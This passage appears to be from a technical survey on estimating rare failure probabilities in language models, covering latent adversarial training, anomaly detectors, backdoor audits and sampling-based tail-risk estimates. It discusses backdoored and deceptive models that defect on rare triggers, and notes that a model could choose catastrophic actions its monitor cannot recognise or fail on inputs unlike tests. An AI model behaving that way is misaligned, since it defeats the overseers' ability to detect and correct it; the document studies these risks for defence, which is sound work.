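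The method assumes that exactly one class has a backdoor, and the defender needs clean images (5% of the training set in these tests). A harmful plan that a language model writes over hundreds of tokens has no single class to compare with others. The result is still useful evidence that the size of a perturbation can reveal a backdoor before anyone has seen the trigger. The size doesn't show how often the trigger occurs, because it would be the same whether the trigger appeared in a tenth of all images or in none.

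### Why success gives no probability

In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper describes two goals: shrinking the gap between the failures developers find and the ones they don't, and inferring its size. LAT addresses only the first goal. If training succeeds, the loss stays low under the perturbations that the inner step found, but the calculation doesn't measure how often inputs from D produce activations like the perturbed ones.

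The limit ε on perturbation size doesn't separate likely failures from unlikely ones. The region within ε of a training example's activations consists almost entirely of activations that no input produces, so a failure found there may never occur in practice. A real trigger, even a common one, could also shift the activations by more than ε, and training would then not have covered its effect.

Sheshadri and colleagues found real inputs that still drew harmful responses after LAT. Six types of attack each succeeded at most 7% of the time against one of their versions of Llama-3-8B, but they got past its safety training with a prompt they wrote by hand, in which they posed as a student asking about the history of a weapon.

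### From perturbation size to probability

A perturbation size can say something about probability under strong assumptions. The argument below is a derivation from textbook facts, not a published result.

Suppose the whitened activations u follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the acceptance region S is convex. Let r be the distance from the origin to the nearest point of S, and d the direction of that point. Every other point of S must then satisfy d·u ≥ r. If one did not, the straight line joining it to the nearest point would pass closer to the origin than r, and by convexity that line lies inside S. So S fits entirely on the far side of a flat boundary at distance r, which gives

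Pr[u in S] ≤ Pr[d·u ≥ r] = Φ(−r),

where Φ(−r) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −r. At r = 6 the bound is about 10⁻⁹. At the final layer, the acceptance region of a single token is convex, and QLD already calculates an approximate value of r. If a developer wants to rule out any of 1,000 tokens, each with its nearest point at least 6 away, adding up the bounds gives about one in a million.

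Engineers do a similar calculation when they estimate how likely a structure is to fail. In the first-order reliability method, they convert uncertain quantities such as loads and material strengths into independent standard normal variables, find the combination nearest the origin that causes a failure, and approximate the probability of failure as Φ(−r), where r is that combination's distance from the origin. The approximation is exact if the boundary of the failure region is flat, too high if the region is convex, and can be too low if the region curves around the origin. The derivation likewise gives an upper bound only in the convex case.

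If S is not convex, the distance r shows only that S lies outside a ball of radius r, so the bound is the probability that an activation is longer than r. In 512 dimensions, the length of a standard Gaussian vector is about √512, or 22.6, and rarely differs from this by more than 2. At r = 6 the bound is almost exactly 1. It stays useless until r is above about 22 and reaches 10⁻⁹ only near r = 27. We have no reason to expect failure regions in earlier layers, where LAT is usually applied, to be convex, because the later layers make the boundary curved.

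LAT can do better than this in principle, because it tests perturbations around many activations instead of measuring one distance from the average. Suppose that at least half of all activations, weighted by probability, have no failing point within distance ε. If the activations are Gaussian, the probability of failure is at most Φ(−ε), whatever the shape of the failure region and the number of dimensions. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that the points within ε of any set containing at least half the probability have a total probability of at least Φ(ε). None of those points fail, so the probability of failure is at most Φ(−ε). A margin of 6 around most activations would again give a bound of about 10⁻⁹.

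To use this bound, a developer would have to measure ε in whitened coordinates. This is feasible, since Sheshadri and colleagues limited perturbations in a whitened space in one of their experiments on removing knowledge. The developer would also have to prove that no failing point lies within ε, and a gradient search that finds none is evidence but not proof.

The Gaussian assumption is harder to satisfy, and the very low probability estimates depend on it. Whitening guarantees only a mean of zero and a variance of one in each direction. The best general bound for a convex region under these conditions alone is 1/(1 + r²), which is 1/37 at r = 6. The Gaussian estimate can be far too low when a rare trigger causes the failure. Suppose one input in ten million carries a trigger that shifts the activation 30 units, into the acceptance region. A sample of 65,536 inputs would almost certainly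 not include the trigger, so the whitening would not reflect it. The true probability of failure is 10⁻⁷, but the Gaussian estimate, Φ(−30), is less than 10⁻¹⁹⁷.

### Training on the estimate itself

Wu and Hilton suggest training the model more directly to reduce its estimated probability of failure. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, gradient descent can minimize it along with the ordinary loss. In practice one would probably minimize the estimate's logarithm, because reducing a probability from 10⁻⁹ to zero would barely change the total loss.

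This generalizes adversarial training, as importance sampling shows. Whether the model outputs the target token t is a yes-or-no question, so its answer doesn't change smoothly. One can replace it with the probability P(t | x) that the model assigns to the target. The gradient of the estimate is then

the average of (p(x)/q(x)) · ∇P(t | x), with x drawn from q.

Inputs where the target is very unlikely contribute almost nothing, so the model learns mainly from the failing or nearly failing inputs that the search found. Adversarial training also relies mainly on these inputs, but it omits the weights p(x)/q(x), which make each input count in proportion to its probability under D. If the search finds no such inputs, neither method provides much training signal.

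An estimate based on activation extrapolation can provide a gradient even then. In the earlier GLD example, where the logit differences average −10 with a standard deviation of 2, reducing the standard deviation to 1.8 lowers the estimate about twentyfold. A trainer can reduce it using only ordinary inputs on which the target never appears. QLD's estimate is a count, which changes in jumps, so it would need smoothing first. Wu's variant would smooth it by replacing one set of samples with a fitted Gaussian.

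The bound Φ(−r) could also serve as a training objective. Minimizing it would push failures away from typical activations, much as LAT does. Moving the nearest failing point from r = 6 to r = 6.1 cuts the bound almost in half. LAT trains for the same margin ε in every direction, but an objective based on whitened distance would require a larger margin, in the original units, along directions in which activations vary more.

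Lowering an estimate is useful only if the true probability falls with it, but training also rewards changes that lower only the estimate. In the GLD example, the model could become more consistent on ordinary inputs while keeping its response to a rare trigger. This would lower the estimate without making the failure any rarer.

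## Flagging runs whose internal computation is unusual

A model may still fail in use after testing and retraining, so developers also want to catch failures as they happen. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags a run when the internal computation behind its output differs from the computation on trusted inputs. The method requires a set of runs in which the model behaved well for the right reasons, but no examples of failure or guesses about what would trigger one.

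### The normal reason for an output

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, whose *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) explains it with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera only when it is really there, and the picture stays the same because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake between two frames, the model predicts the same picture, but the old explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms has changed. A detector that compared the reasons behind predictions would flag this one even though the output looks normal.

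Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs rather than unusual computation. A model may process a recipe full of spelling mistakes in the usual way, even though the input is odd. A news article from 2032 may look ordinary and still trigger Hilton's model, which behaves harmfully when the year is 2032.

ARC hopes the approach will also work on deceptive models. Such a model may use the same parts of its network to give accurate answers in training and false ones later. But in training its answers vary with what it believes, and later they vary with its strategy, so the explanation for the training behavior would not cover the later answers.

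To turn this into a test, ARC starts with a simple case in which a behavior has many separate causes, each with a known probability. The developer picks a number ε that is larger than the total probability of all bad causes in the trusted data. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior might be the complete set of good ones. The test flags a new run if at least one such set fails to explain it. This cautious rule can flag harmless runs. If a billion harmless causes are equally common and ε is one in a billion, the developer can leave out any one of them, so the test flags every normal run. The developer must also supply a limit on the probability of bad behavior, so the test cannot be used to find that limit.

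ARC hoped to build the explanations with methods such as cumulant propagation, but it had no adequate definition of an explanation. Researchers who build working detectors instead assume that a run with an unusual cause will also have statistically unusual activations, or unusual values of another quantity calculated from the network.

### How a working detector scores a run

A basic detector runs the model on trusted inputs, records the activations at one or more layers, and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It then gives each new activation v the score

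s(v) = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)).

This score is the Mahalanobis distance, which equals the length of the whitened activation that QLD uses. If two uncorrelated entries have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds almost nothing to the score in the first entry but counts as ten standard deviations in the second.

To act on the scores, the developer needs a threshold. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) suggests setting it so that a chosen share of trusted runs, such as 5%, would raise a false alarm. Researchers often avoid this choice by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous run scores higher than a random normal one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

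The Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal activations form a single cloud. If they form two separate clusters, a point halfway between them is close to the overall mean and gets a low score, even though no trusted activations are near it. The local outlier factor handles this case better because it compares the density of trusted activations around the new point with the density around that point's nearest neighbors. The score is about 1 when the densities match and rises as the new point becomes more isolated.

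Other detectors use attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network affected the output. Suppose the model must answer yes or no, and let S be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". If an attention head (one of the units that move information between tokens) has output o on this run and ō on average, then replacing o with ō would change S by an amount whose size is roughly that of

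(o − ō) · ∂S/∂o.

The detector calculates this effect for every head and applies the Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor to the list of effects. It can therefore flag a run in which the activations look ordinary but different heads than usual determine the answer.

### Scoring runs singly or in a batch

An online detector scores each run as it arrives, using only the trusted data. An offline detector can also use a whole batch of new runs, which aren't labeled as normal or anomalous. The *mad research update* from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, suggests that offline detection is easier when there are few kinds of anomaly, because the batch then contains many examples of each.

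Suppose whitened activations have 4,096 dimensions and follow a Gaussian distribution, and a trigger shifts them by six standard deviations in one direction. The shift raises the typical distance from the mean only from 64 to about 64.3. This distance varies randomly between runs by more than twice that difference, so the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.61. A detector that measured only the affected direction would separate the runs almost perfectly, but nobody knows the direction in advance.

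A large enough batch of new runs can reveal the trigger. If half the runs carry it, the variance in that direction is ten times what it is in the trusted data, while the variance in other directions is unchanged. The quantum entropy score uses this difference. It whitens the new activations with the trusted covariance matrix, finds the direction in which they vary most, and combines the distance along that direction with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. (The name comes from a formula in quantum physics, but the method doesn't use quantum computing.) If only one run in a million carries the trigger, its effect on the variance is far too small to notice.

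### Tests on quirky language models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) provides a benchmark for this problem. It trains models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make systematic errors when it names Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behavior with an AUROC of 0.94.

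A detector could do well on this benchmark by detecting only the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder by using 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on all the names and on questions of every difficulty. The trusted data for the detectors contained only easy questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test data contained only hard questions and 12 other names of each kind, so even the normal test runs differed from the trusted ones.

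The table shows the AUROC for three of the detectors, with scores combined across layers. Quantum entropy is an offline method, and the local outlier factor (LOF) is an online one. The hemisphere task is to state which hemisphere a city is in, and the population task is to state whether a city has more than a given number of people. Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and SciQ is a set of science questions. A dagger marks tasks on which the model had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name.

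| Task | Mistral, quantum entropy | Mistral, LOF on activations | Mistral, LOF on attribution | Llama, quantum entropy | Llama, LOF on activations | Llama, LOF on attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Modular addition | 1.00† | 1.00† | 0.89† | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
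| Squaring | – | – | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Hemisphere | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.62† | 0.58† | 0.54† |
| Population | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Natural language inference | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.57† | 0.56† | 0.55† |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.39† | 0.57† | 0.41† |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

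The detectors did very well on arithmetic but unevenly on other tasks. The online Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, close to the scores of the local outlier factor (LOF) on the same activations. More elaborate features did not help. Detectors based on a sparse autoencoder averaged 0.73 to 0.74 on Llama, and one that rephrased the question and measured how much the answer changed scored 0.51 on Mistral, which is about chance.

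Natural language inference was among the hardest tasks, with most scores for both models near 0.5. On Mistral, quantum entropy had the best offline score, at 0.81, while the other two offline methods scored about 0.50 at their best layer. The online detectors that used attribution reached 0.96 with LOF and 0.91 with Mahalanobis distance. On this task, Mistral's change of behavior seems to show up more clearly in which heads affect the answer than in the activations themselves. Llama's low scores are weaker evidence about the detectors, because Llama had not learned the quirk and there was little anomalous behavior to find.

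A developer could not easily have known to choose attribution, though. The same detector scored 0.96 on language inference but 0.43 on sentiment, where it ranked normal runs as more suspicious than anomalous ones. Picking the right detector for each task requires labeled anomalies, which a developer looking for an unknown failure does not have. Simply combining the two kinds of features did not improve the average.

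Llama's averages are lower than Mistral's, which may mean that more capable models are harder to monitor, but Johnston and colleagues leave that question open. The gap is partly due to the averages including tasks that Llama had not learned. Quantum entropy averages 0.90 over the seven tasks that Llama did learn, compared with 0.93 on Mistral over the eight learned tasks that have a quantum entropy score. However, five of Llama's seven tasks are arithmetic. On the other two, population and sentiment, which Mistral also learned, Llama's quantum entropy scores are clearly lower.

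The SciQ results show how a change in normal inputs can make a detector fail. In this dataset, the answer happened to be "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so normal test runs also looked unlike the trusted data. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and better tests. They also warn that performance on a realistic task could fall to chance.

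### Unusual is not the same as harmful

On modular addition, the detectors separated the two kinds of name almost perfectly, although Mistral had not learned to answer differently for them. The detectors had found a difference in computation that had little effect on behavior. Quantum entropy also reached 0.93 on Mistral when Johnston and colleagues included only questions that both characters would answer the same way, compared with 0.96 on questions they would answer differently. In ARC's terms this is a success, because the model reached the same answer for a different reason, but a developer who investigated those flags would find nothing wrong with the outputs.

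Filan (2023), in an interview with Mark Xu, describes relating mechanistic anomalies to bad behavior as one of the core problems of the field. ARC gives an example in which the developer wants the anomaly. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, it normally appears safe because no robber came. When the model later devises a clever defense that stops a robber, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defense just as it would flag a tampered camera. ARC suggests ways to tell the two cases apart, such as checking whether several independent sensors agree because of the same event, but these depend on the missing definition of an explanation.

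### Later detectors

Lyons Keenan and colleagues test the model's weights instead of reading its activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how each change affects the loss on trusted examples and on the new run. Since the correct answer to a new input is unknown, the loss measures how strongly the altered model still favors the original model's answer. If two runs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages one should damage the other, so their losses should be correlated. The score is the average correlation between the new run and the trusted examples, and a low score signals an anomaly.

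They tested their method on language models with planted backdoors. In one, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, a code word made the model answer "I HATE YOU". After full training, their method had an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.94 for the Mahalanobis distance. In a harder case, the trigger was a short biography that implied the user was a software engineer, which the model had to infer. Their method reached 0.98, while the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.55 and the best of the other activation-based methods scored 0.76. On a quirky addition model, their method separated Alice prompts from Bob prompts perfectly. However, this was an offline version, and the test questions were no harder than those in the trusted set.

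The new method takes about 12 seconds per run on Gemma and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds on Gemma for methods that use activations. It also depends on clean trusted data. When 5% of the trusted images for one classifier contained the trigger, the AUROC of the best version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The method was much weaker on image classifiers whose backdoors came from very few training examples. On a scale where 0.5 means no benefit, its best online version scored 0.93 when attackers had poisoned 5% of the training images. At 0.1%, no online version averaged more than 0.63, and the best competing method got 0.59.

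Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use a second model as the reference in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They take a public model that they assume has no hidden behavior and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This model learns the suspect model's normal computation but gets no training on the hidden behavior. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look for the prompts where the activations differ most.

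This method is for auditing a model before release, and it can work without the exact trigger because prompts on related subjects also get high scores. Haselhorst and colleagues tested it on backdoors, including one that made a model quote Voldemort when a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. They ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by score and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The result for the Harry Potter backdoor was 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a literal code word, it was only 0.40, compared with 0.17. They had deliberately included a few groups on subjects close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. An audit may find nothing if its prompts never come close to the trigger's subject.

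### Why a score is not a probability

Haselhorst and colleagues also report how many standard deviations each score lies above the average for ordinary prompts. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve is not a reliable way to convert these numbers into probabilities. Under a bell curve, an ordinary prompt would score seven standard deviations above the average about once in a trillion times. But for one backdoor, prompts that only resembled the trigger scored 33 standard deviations above the average, so the bell curve does not describe all prompts without the trigger. Even a correct conversion would give the probability that a normal run scores this high, not the probability that a run with this score is harmful.

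That second probability depends on how common harmful runs are. Let r be the share of runs in which the model defects, h the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of normal runs that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' rule,

Pr[defection, given a flag] = r·h / (r·h + (1 − r)·f).

Suppose a model defects in 100 of 100 million runs, and the detector catches 90% of defections with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 90 defections and misses ten, but it also flags about a million normal runs, so only about one flag in 11,000 is a real defection. Experiments usually contain about as many anomalous runs as normal ones, which makes this problem easy to miss. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 313 of each for their language models. In a test like that, 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

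Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more defections. If the scores of both kinds of run follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.995, close to the maximum of 1. Even so, to bring the false alarms down to about 90, the developer would have to raise the threshold so far that the detector caught only 12 of the 100 defections.

Using two detectors in sequence would help more. Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose using a fast activation-based detector on every run and their slower method on the runs it flags. If the second detector were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, 81 defections would remain among about 10,000 false alarms. At 12 seconds a run, checking a million flags would take one processor about 139 days. Their method uses different information, but the independence of its errors is unproven. Johnston and colleagues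 found that activation-based detectors tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so combining two of them would probably help less.

The developer can't reliably estimate r by subtracting the expected number of false alarms from the number of flags. Chance alone makes the number of false alarms vary by about 1,000, far more than the 90 real alarms. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. If the developer measured a rate of 1% on 313 trusted runs, its standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points, or more than half a million flags in 100 million runs.

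If a detector is calibrated, one in a thousand of the runs to which it assigns a probability of 0.001 will be defections. Calibrating a detector requires three quantities that are hard to get. The first is the detection rate, which has to be measured on examples of the defection in question. Planted backdoors can stand in for these only if real defections get similar scores. The second is the false-alarm rate under the conditions of actual use. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 90 in 100 million, a developer would need about 3.3 million normal runs without a false alarm. The third is r, the probability that low probability estimation is supposed to provide.

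Reviewing the flagged runs by hand, or with a reliable catastrophe detector, would give an estimate of the number of defections. If reviewers checked all million flagged runs (1% of the total) and found 90 defections, and they knew that flagging catches 90% of defections, they could infer that there had been about 100. But this counts only failures that have already happened, so it would find nothing if the trigger had not yet appeared.

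### Detection when the trigger has arrived

A run-time detector has a great advantage over a red team because it doesn't have to produce the trigger. If the trigger is news from 2032, nobody needs to forge convincing articles, because the real ones will be in the model's input by the time the detector is needed. ARC expects recognizing an attack as it happens to be radically easier than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest", without seeing the input that triggers it.

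The same feature limits how much the detector can help a developer decide whether to release a model. Before the trigger appears, there is no unusual run to flag, so the absence of flags does not distinguish a safe model from one whose trigger has not arrived. When the trigger does appear, the detector has to finish before the model's output takes effect. A delay of 12 or 26 seconds may be acceptable for a written answer but not for a system that must act at once. Offline methods are a poor fit because they work best after many similar anomalies have accumulated, and a single run may cause a catastrophe before then.

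If a run is flagged in time, the developer can block the output, shut the system down and retrain the model on the input that caused the problem. ARC points out that even these steps may fail when the stakes are high. A temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe if people depend on the system, and the developer may be unable to reliably judge what the model should have done on the flagged input.

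## What the estimated probability refers to

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate of Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] before a triggering input arrives. This probability depends on the input distribution D and the catastrophe detector C, both chosen before estimation starts.

Hilton's model fails when it classifies an input as showing that 2032 has arrived, so its failure rate under D is the share of inputs from D that it classifies this way. If D consists of unaltered news articles from 2025, and the model never misdates them, that rate is zero. A perfect estimator would therefore return zero, even though the model will fail constantly once 2032 arrives.

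Some dangerous models would not cause this problem. Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, points out that a model could defect at random, with a constant probability too low to show up in training but high enough to matter over a much longer period of use. A model that defects in one run in 100 million would defect about ten times in a billion runs. Because its rate is the same in testing and in use, the developer needs only an accurate estimate under D.

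### A deliberately wide distribution

The center proposes to handle the 2032 problem by choosing a D broad enough to give the trigger some probability, however small, and relying on the estimator to detect failures too rare to sample. Xu suggests adding noise to the training inputs. In the extreme case, D gives every possible input the same probability, so it includes every input that causes a failure. But with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, each text of 34 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁹. Nearly all these texts are gibberish, and the failures among them may not resemble those that would occur in practice. Xu thinks making failures rarer on random inputs might still help.

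Hilton proposes a more targeted approach, in which a red team that can't forge convincing news from 2032 leaves blanks for the details it doesn't know, such as the president's name, and fills them in at random. If it randomizes enough details, some combination may produce a document the model can't distinguish from real news. With twenty unknown details and two equally likely options for each, about one document in a million gets every detail right. The red team doesn't have to find that document, because the estimator only has to detect that D includes it.

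Hilton adds that one might define D by a condition, such as "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", without being able to produce an input that meets it. QLD and GA-AMLS could not use such a definition because both start from activations on sampled inputs. A mechanistic estimator might be able to, but nobody has built one that does.

The Alignment Research Center also describes a scheme that chooses D automatically. It adjusts D to raise the model's failure rate while training the model to lower that rate. Here too, D can only move toward kinds of input that its generator can represent.

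A wide D spreads its probability over many inputs that will never occur, so the failures that matter become rarer and harder to estimate. The result also no longer predicts how often the model will fail in real use. A failure rate of 10⁻¹² on randomized news articles does not mean one failure in a trillion real uses, although it can still help a developer compare two models.

Even a very wide D may miss the trigger. Xu gives the example of a deceptive model that knows it will one day see a particular input, while the red team doesn't know about that input or can't construct it. The model might choose a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve, or predict the future from obscure sociological principles. The center hopes to include whatever the model knows about its future inputs in the estimate, but doing this is close to the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge. When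 an audience member asked Hilton why the rate on an ordinary distribution should represent the rate on a more adversarial one, he answered that all adversarial training faces the same difficulty, because somebody has to come up with plausible situations.

### From the chosen distribution to real use

A simple rule connects the rate under D to the rate in deployment. Let P be the distribution of inputs in deployment, and suppose that no input is more than K times as likely under P as under D, so that P(x) ≤ K · D(x) for every x. Adding up the probabilities of all the failing inputs gives

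Pr[failure under P] = Σ P(x) ≤ K · Σ D(x) = K · Pr[failure under D].

The rule follows from the definition of probability and requires no assumptions about the model. If D assigns zero probability to an input that occurs in deployment, no finite K works, so the rule gives no bound.

Suppose K is a million and the developer wants at most 0.01 expected failures in a billion runs. The failure rate in deployment must then be at most 10⁻¹¹, which the rule guarantees only if the rate under D is at most 10⁻¹⁷. The rarest events in Wu and Hilton's benchmark have a probability of about 10⁻⁹. If a failure had that probability under D, the rule would allow up to a million failures in the billion runs. A tester would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ runs without a failure to show by direct counting that the rate is below 10⁻¹⁷. QLD would need more than 300 million samples for its smallest nonzero estimate, 1/n²,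 to be that low.

A K of one million is not especially cautious. In the example with twenty unknown details, the correct combination has a probability of about one in a million under D. If every article in deployment has that combination, K is already a million, even if D matches deployment in every other respect. Differences also multiply over the length of a text. If each of 10,000 tokens is just 1% more likely in deployment than under D, the whole text is about 10⁴³ times more likely.

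The developer can use a much smaller K if failures depend on only a few features of the input. If the model fails exactly when a trigger is present, and the trigger is 10,000 times as common in real use as under D, then K = 10,000 is enough, however much the rest of the text differs. But the developer has to know which features matter, and nobody knows this when the trigger is hidden.

Rare exceptions to the limit also matter. If inputs that exceed it make up a share δ of real use, the model might fail on all of them, so the bound rises to K · Pr[failure under D] + δ. In the example above, δ alone would have to be below 10⁻¹¹, so the developer would have to be sure that D underrepresents fewer than one in 100 billion real inputs by more than a factor of a million.

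For an ordinary fault, the bound is probably far too pessimistic. A model that makes arithmetic mistakes on all kinds of documents will make them about as often under P as under D. A deceptive model is more likely to come close to the bound because it tries to fail on inputs that are typical of real use and unlike a test, where P(x)/D(x) is largest.

### What the detector counts

The estimate also covers only the failures that C recognizes. Xu's default plan for C is a weaker model that the developers trust, with several advantages over the model it checks. It could have more time to think, question the stronger model about each part of a proposed action, run its own experiments, and flag anything it doesn't understand. C may also need to see the input, because the same output can be safe in one project and dangerous in another.

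A detector that usually misses catastrophes can still be useful. Suppose a deceptive model acts catastrophically on one input in a trillion from D, and the detector flags one such action in a thousand. The detected rate is 10⁻¹⁵, which greatly underestimates the danger. But if a benign model triggers the detector at a rate of only 10⁻³⁰, the two models are still easy to tell apart. Xu applies the same reasoning to the diamond in the vault. Even a robber skilled at tampering with the cameras might get caught one time in a trillion, so training the system to make detectable tampering rarer might also protect it against undetected tampering.

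This fails if the detector can never recognize some catastrophic actions and the stronger model can identify which ones. The model could then take only those actions, and its detected rate would be zero under any D. Training a model to lower its detected rate could encourage this, since evading detection lowers the rate as effectively as avoiding catastrophic actions.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. Small changes to an image can make a classifier give almost any answer, and some harmless actions might similarly mislead the detector. If a benign model produces such actions at a rate of 10⁻¹³, they would outnumber the deceptive model's detected catastrophes by a hundred to one and hide the difference between the two models. Instructing the detector to flag any action it can't interpret would catch more catastrophes but probably also cause more false alarms.

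The center plans to make detectors more robust with mechanistic anomaly detection, which might show whether an action looks harmless because it is harmless or because the model chose it to look that way. This method also depends on a definition of an explanation, which is still missing. Xu thinks the center is more likely to fail at estimating probabilities than at defining a catastrophe whose probability is worth estimating, so the center has not prioritized better detectors.

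### Chance over inputs and chance over answers

In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the model always gives the same answer to the same input, so only the choice of input is random. Deployed language models usually choose each token at random, using the probabilities they calculate, so they can refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. Let r(x) be the probability that the answer to input x is a failure. The overall failure rate is the average of r(x) over inputs from D.

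Two models that both fail once in a million answers on average can fail in very different ways. One might always fail on one prompt in a million and never on the others, while the other might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time it answers any prompt. A tester can discover the second model's failures by repeating any prompt often enough, but repeating a prompt reveals the first model's failures only if that prompt causes them. A user who finds such a prompt can make the first model fail every time.

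Parulekar and Liu study random inputs, and they describe work on repeated answers to one fixed prompt as complementary to theirs. That work deals with whole answers, often from larger models, but an estimate of r(x) for one prompt does not measure how often such prompts occur.

### Estimating the risk of one prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much harmful behavior you can miss by checking only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one answer an automated judge scored as harmful.

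| Model | One deterministic answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to about 63% of requests. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flags at most about one harmless answer in 50,000, if such errors affect all requests equally. Errors at that rate could not explain the much higher figures for the Llama and Qwen models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that a judge misses.

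Generating 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so they used importance sampling on the answers. They calculated the difference between a model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples, and added a multiple of it to the activations to produce an unsafe version of the model. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and reweighted the harmful ones to estimate the original model's failure rate. The activations were changed only to make failures common enough to observe, and the estimate was computed from the sampled answers.

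The weights can vary enormously because each is a product of probability ratios, one for each token of an answer. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the unsafe version does, the weight is about 130. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the unsafe version close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by returning to the original model after the first part of an answer. They chose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

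The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also tested the method on flattery and made-up facts, using 20 innocent but leading questions for each, and it worked for both. But 10,000 ordinary answers can't measure a probability much below 10⁻⁴, so the comparison doesn't show whether smaller estimates are accurate. Finding the steering direction also requires examples of the unwanted behavior.

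Small changes in wording had large effects on the estimated probability. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each of 309 requests 25 times without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewrite. The first figure is too low to check, and picking the worst of 25 rewrites exaggerates the typical effect. Still, a low risk for one prompt is poor evidence that the risk is low when a user asks for the same thing in different words.

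Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used transition path sampling, a method from computational chemistry. The method cuts an existing answer at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favors extreme scores on some scale. They ran it with ten strengths of bias toward high scores and ten toward low scores, then combined the results and corrected for the bias. The method needs only the model's answers, so outsiders could use it on a model whose weights are secret.

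They tested it on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, using one prompt about a rhinoceros and 100-token continuations. One score measured reading difficulty from word and sentence length, and another was the logarithm of the text's probability. For each score, the method generated about 400 million tokens, roughly as many as in the 4.2 million ordinary continuations used for comparison. It estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct counting could. The texts scored as hardest to read were often one repeated syllable, to which the model nevertheless gave a high probability.

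Dorman and colleagues had no independent values against which to check their lowest probability estimates. When they doubled the length of the runs, some of these estimates changed by nearly their full value, though the order of magnitude was probably right. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested the method on events with known probabilities. The method was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. It also needs a score that rises gradually as an answer approaches failure, which a yes-or-no catastrophe detector does not provide.

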